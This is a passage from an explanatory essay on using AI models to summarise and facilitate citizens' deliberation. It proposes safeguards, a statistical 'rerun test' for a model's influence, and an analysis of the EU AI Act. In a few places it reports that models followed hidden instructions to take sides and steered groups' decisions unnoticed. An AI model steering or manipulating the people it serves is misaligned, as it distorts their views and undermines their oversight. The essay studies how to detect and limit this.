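| Sort answers by topic | Carla's answer goes under "supporters" and her condition disappears | Links from each topic to the original words, and a list of answers that fitted nowhere |
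| Paraphrase or summarise | Elsa's objection becomes a worry about whether young people are ready | Confirmation from the people concerned, and the count for and against |
| Propose a compromise | Dev takes the model's idea for a concession from Amira | A label on the proposal, rival drafts, a human editor, a secret vote and a place to record dissent |
| Argue for an option | The model writes more than all the members together | A request from the members beforehand, equal effort for the other options, and a different system to draft the statement |

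Each role also needs the safeguards of the roles above it. Members should always know that a model is doing the work and be able to carry on without it. The same scale applies to messages in a live discussion. "Elsa, we haven't heard from you" is a light intervention if the model treats everyone alike, but a question that introduces a new option is a proposal.

Official categories of AI tools describe tasks and don't settle how much a model may do. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the tools into nine types, such as transcription, sense-making and facilitation. Sense-making is one of the most common types, but a council that announces a "sense-making" tool could mean software that files answers by topic or software that rewrites them.

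Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. Links show where each sentence came from, but every sentence of the majority summary could have a correct link even if the model left out Dev's and Elsa's reasons. The list of unused answers therefore matters as much as the links. Rival drafts help only if they differ, so at least one should come from another model, another set of instructions or a resident.

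A human editor needs the original answers as well as the draft. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes a citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where 40 people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each participant received a summary in their own language, generated by Dembrane's software and reviewed by a facilitator. This review is sensible, but a reviewer who reads only some of the languages can't check all the translations.

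Participants also need a real way to proceed without the AI. In a negotiation, Tessler and colleagues expect that all the parties would have to agree beforehand to use AI. Five residents could follow that rule, but in a consultation of thousands, one person's refusal would stop everyone from using it. A large consultation can instead accept answers on paper or in person, but if staff scan the letters into the same model, the AI still processes the answers of people who tried to avoid it.

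### Who writes the prompt and chooses the model

The prompt is the written instruction for what the model should do with people's answers. Suppose the town council has already promised to lower the voting age, and writes the prompt itself: "Summarise residents' views and identify a constructive way forward on votes at 16." The phrase "way forward" implies that something ought to change, so the model may treat Elsa's view as an obstacle.

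An organiser with a stake in the result can also keep rerunning the model until it produces a convenient draft. If each draft has a 30% chance of recommending an unconditional change, an organiser who generates ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The council could then publish that draft and a fair prompt, and nobody would know about the other nine drafts.

A human facilitator can refuse an improper instruction or warn the group about it. Models do this less reliably. In the experiments with slanted chatbots and writing assistants, the models followed hidden instructions to take sides.

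Facilitators also face this problem when they work without AI. Peacebuilders told Beacock and Saltz that promising a donor a particular output could be unhelpful or even destructive for local groups, and that it was better to let communities decide what to produce. By the same reasoning, the body that will use a statement shouldn't have sole control of the system that writes it.

The council can reasonably set the question and explain what it has the power to change. A small panel with members from both sides, such as Amira and Dev, could then agree on the prompt, choose the model and fix the number of drafts. The organiser should publish these choices before collecting any answers, and keep every draft. If the panel can't agree on a prompt, each side could write one, and the group could see which points appear with both prompts. Opposite biases might then offset each other.

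The choice of model is harder, because nobody on the panel can inspect its training. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such systems. The OECD's *What can governments do?*, the recommendations chapter of the same report, advises governments to avoid contracts that lock them into one supplier and to consider open standards and open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and if they are public, an outside researcher can rerun exactly the same model later. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

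Publishing the prompt and the model's name is necessary, but it doesn't remove the facilitator's influence. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully open about how it works. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, who develops an AI tool that helps people reflect on their views: "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." The instruction that tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion didn't mention abortion, so a panel reading it would have had little reason to object.

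### The rerun test

Organisers can look for such effects by keeping the participants' answers fixed, changing one part of the system, and comparing the results. The part could be the model, the prompt or the order of the answers. Since the same model can write a different statement each time, organisers have to run each version many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

They can then define the influence of the change as the distance between the two distributions of outcomes. A standard measure is the total variation distance:

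*D* = ½ × Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ is the share of runs in which one version produces outcome *k*, *q*ₖ is the share for the other version, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. *D* is 0 if every outcome has the same share in both versions, and 1 if the versions have no outcomes in common.

Suppose the council runs model A 100 times on the residents' five answers, then another 100 times without changing anything, and then runs model B 100 times with the same prompt. Two people who don't know which model wrote which statement sort the statements by recommendation. The figures are invented.

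| What the statement recommends | Model A | Model A again, unchanged | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Lower it once schools teach how government works | 40 | 43 | 35 |
| Nothing; it only records the disagreement | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| Keep it at 18 for now | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| Distance from the first column | n/a | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Model B's shares differ from model A's by 20, 5, 20 and 5 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is 25 points, so *D* is 0.25. Model A recommends lowering the voting age, with or without a condition, in 70% of runs, and B does so in 45%. The council is therefore 25 percentage points more likely to read such a recommendation if model A is used instead of B.

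Model A's two batches also differ, by 0.09, although the system did not change. Two batches of 100 runs from a system with A's frequencies would differ by about that much on average, so a distance of 0.09 between two models would not be evidence that the models differ.

To check whether chance could explain 0.25, the council can mix A's first batch with B's, deal the 200 statements at random into two piles of 100, and calculate *D* for the piles. If it repeats this several thousand times, *D* will be at least 0.25 in well under 1% of the deals. Larger batches also reduce the noise. With 1,000 runs in each batch, identical systems would differ by only about 0.03 on average.

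Repeated runs of the same model can also differ, which *D* doesn't measure. Two runs of model A would give different recommendations 70% of the time (1 − 0.3² − 0.4² − 0.2² − 0.1²). Even if every available model had the same frequencies as A, so that *D* was zero for every pair, the recommendation the residents saw would depend heavily on chance. The council should also report how often two runs of the same model differ. If that figure is high, the council could show the residents several statements, or ask the model only to record their disagreement.

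The acceptable distance between two systems' outputs depends on the role the group has given them. Two transcription systems should produce almost the same text. If the systems propose compromises, they may differ, as two mediators would, provided the residents know that these are proposals. A large distance between two summaries is more worrying, because people expect a summary to report what they said.

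The comparison should include statements by trained people where possible, in case the models share a bias. The result also depends on the categories, since "Most of the group supports votes at 16" and "the group disagrees" could both count as recommending nothing. The people who sort the statements should therefore also note whether each one gives the count and includes each resident's reason. Their notes would show whether B dropped Dev's reason more often than Amira's.

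Finally, the answers stay fixed only until participants respond to a draft. Carla was responding to A's draft and might have critiqued B's differently. Testing the critique round therefore requires an experiment with real groups.

### Why satisfaction scores cannot replace the test

Asking participants whether they were happy with the statement would be easier, but it would not show whether the choice of model affects the recommendation, because each participant sees only one system's statement. Groups with model A and groups with model B could both rate their statements 4.5 out of 5 even if one model recommended the reform far more often than the other.

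Participants may even give high scores to a facilitator that steers them. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. The charity experiments measured preferences for a facilitator separately from the division of money, and participants liked having facilitators that also shifted the division.

Satisfaction scores are still worth collecting, mainly because low scores can show where a problem is. If Dev and Elsa are much less satisfied than the others, the organiser should check what the model did with their answers. The organiser still needs to run the test even if all five people are satisfied.

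### Practice and guidance in late 2026

In Taiwan, AI facilitators have taken part in what Audrey Tang, the country's cyber ambassador, calls alignment assemblies. Tang describes one about online fakes, in which some 400 people met in 45 rooms of about ten. People in a room could see the transcript, how far they agreed, and how their ideas might combine. The organisers used AI to produce a report on all the rooms the same day, a task that usually takes several days. By the end of that day, more than 85% of the participants had voted for the final package of policies.

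Tang likens the AI to a chess clock and contrasts it with a system that replaces human judgement. The comparison understates the AI's role, because it summarised the discussion and showed people how their ideas might combine, which comes close to proposing a compromise. The vote was a real check, since participants could have rejected the package while they still remembered the discussion. But support for the package doesn't show that people wanted every policy in it, or that another model would have led them to the same package.

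Even timekeeping has some influence on a group, as the turn-taking rule at Yale did. Chwalisz and colleagues at DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, object to AI moderators that enforce rigid speaking times regardless of the context or the speaker's emotions. They judge a tool by whether it strengthens people's own abilities or does the work in their place. They oppose giving a transcript to a model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said", but they accept a first summary that a facilitator has reviewed and the group then revises.

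They also suggest that AI could flag when an emerging consensus hasn't dealt with a strong objection, which would counter the tendency to press for agreement. This advice is useful, but it doesn't replace a test of influence, because a group can revise a summary thoroughly and still keep its framing. One of the paper's four authors runs Dembrane, whose software is among its favourable examples, so an independent evaluation of those examples would be stronger evidence.

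The professional facilitators in the Jigsaw study wanted to be able to adapt a summarising tool quickly to the conversation they were facilitating. They also wanted to shape the reasoning of a tool that predicts the effects of policies, and to show that reasoning to participants. Many had found that people accept AI more readily when it solves a problem they can see, such as an unmanageable number of submissions. By that standard, five residents who each submit one sentence have little reason to use a model.

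The OECD advises governments more broadly to tell citizens when a consultation uses AI, give them a way to seek redress, and audit the systems. It also says that AI should supplement human work and that governments shouldn't use it to predict citizens' views instead of asking for them. One of its examples is the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, which also explains how to object to a decision that relied on one. The OECD lists limited actionable guidance among the current obstacles, and its own advice on audits doesn't specify what an auditor should measure. The rerun test would be a good starting point for auditing a facilitator.

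### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk assessment and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes influencing the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply this category to local as well as national votes, and to people's decisions about whether to vote.

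Under the draft, a system's category depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, not on who uses it or whether it changes anyone's vote. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of examples, classes both chatbots that persuade voters to support a candidate or policy and AI tools that match voters to parties as high-risk. Neutral research on public opinion is not high-risk. None of the examples is a tool for public deliberation.

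Most AI facilitators therefore probably fall outside this category. The residents are advising a council, and their votes on drafts are neither an election nor a referendum. If the town did hold a referendum on votes at 16, a chatbot that its provider designed to win residents over would be high-risk. A facilitator designed for balanced discussion probably would not be, even if it shifted votes. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the draft's requirement that a system aim at electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it".

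A rule about intended purpose leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover unintended steering, like that in the charity experiments. A rerun test can detect steering whether or not it was intended.

Mediation is closer to the Act's scope. The Act classifies systems as high-risk if they help a judge interpret facts and apply the law, or do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, which can include mediation. A model that assessed what Paul and Hazel were each entitled to under family law might be high-risk.

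The European Commission also distinguishes between transcribing and summarising, two of the roles in the scale above. Software that only transcribes a court hearing is not high-risk, but it could become high-risk if it also summarises or selects the key arguments. In a public consultation, a model can go from transcribing to summarising without entering a stricter legal category.

Adding a human reviewer wouldn't by itself take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, because the system's purpose would stay the same. If a facilitator talks to people, its provider probably has to tell them it is an AI, since the European Commission notes that the Act's transparency rules cover even neutral chatbots that give information about elections.

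According to EPD, the Commission will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. A council that wants limits on a deliberation tool will mostly have to write them into its own rules and contracts.

### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard takes somebody's time. The rerun test takes none of the participants' time if the organiser runs it on trial answers before the meeting. Enríquez and colleagues report that the cost of running models has been falling roughly tenfold a year, so several hundred runs on five short answers are cheap, although people still have to read and sort the statements. Checks during the meeting demand more of participants, because another critique round, a list of unused answers and a vote on each disputed sentence could easily double the length of a 15-minute procedure.

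Some participants may leave before the end. If a consultation starts with 1,000 people and loses 5% of those who remain at each extra step, about 815 are left after four extra steps. People who work shifts, look after small children or find long texts difficult are more likely to leave, so the final statement might represent the most patient residents better than the town as a whole. The OECD wants governments to use the efficiency gains from AI to pay for in-person and low-tech ways of taking part, which would help some of these people stay involved.

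More material can also make checking worse. The facilitators told Beacock and Saltz that too much text could overwhelm participants. They also saw a drawback in AI's perfect recall, because groups often reach agreement when members let go of earlier concerns, and a complete record can draw them back into old disputes. Links to the original words protect Dev from misquotation but may tie him to a view he no longer holds, so he should be able to mark an answer as out of date.

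The checks can be divided up. The organiser or an outside auditor can do the rerun test, and a paid random sample of participants can compare the statement with the original answers. Other participants then need only the draft, the count for and against, and an easy way to object. Five residents advising a council can simply attach their five original sentences to the statement, so any councillor who doubts the summary can read them in under a minute.
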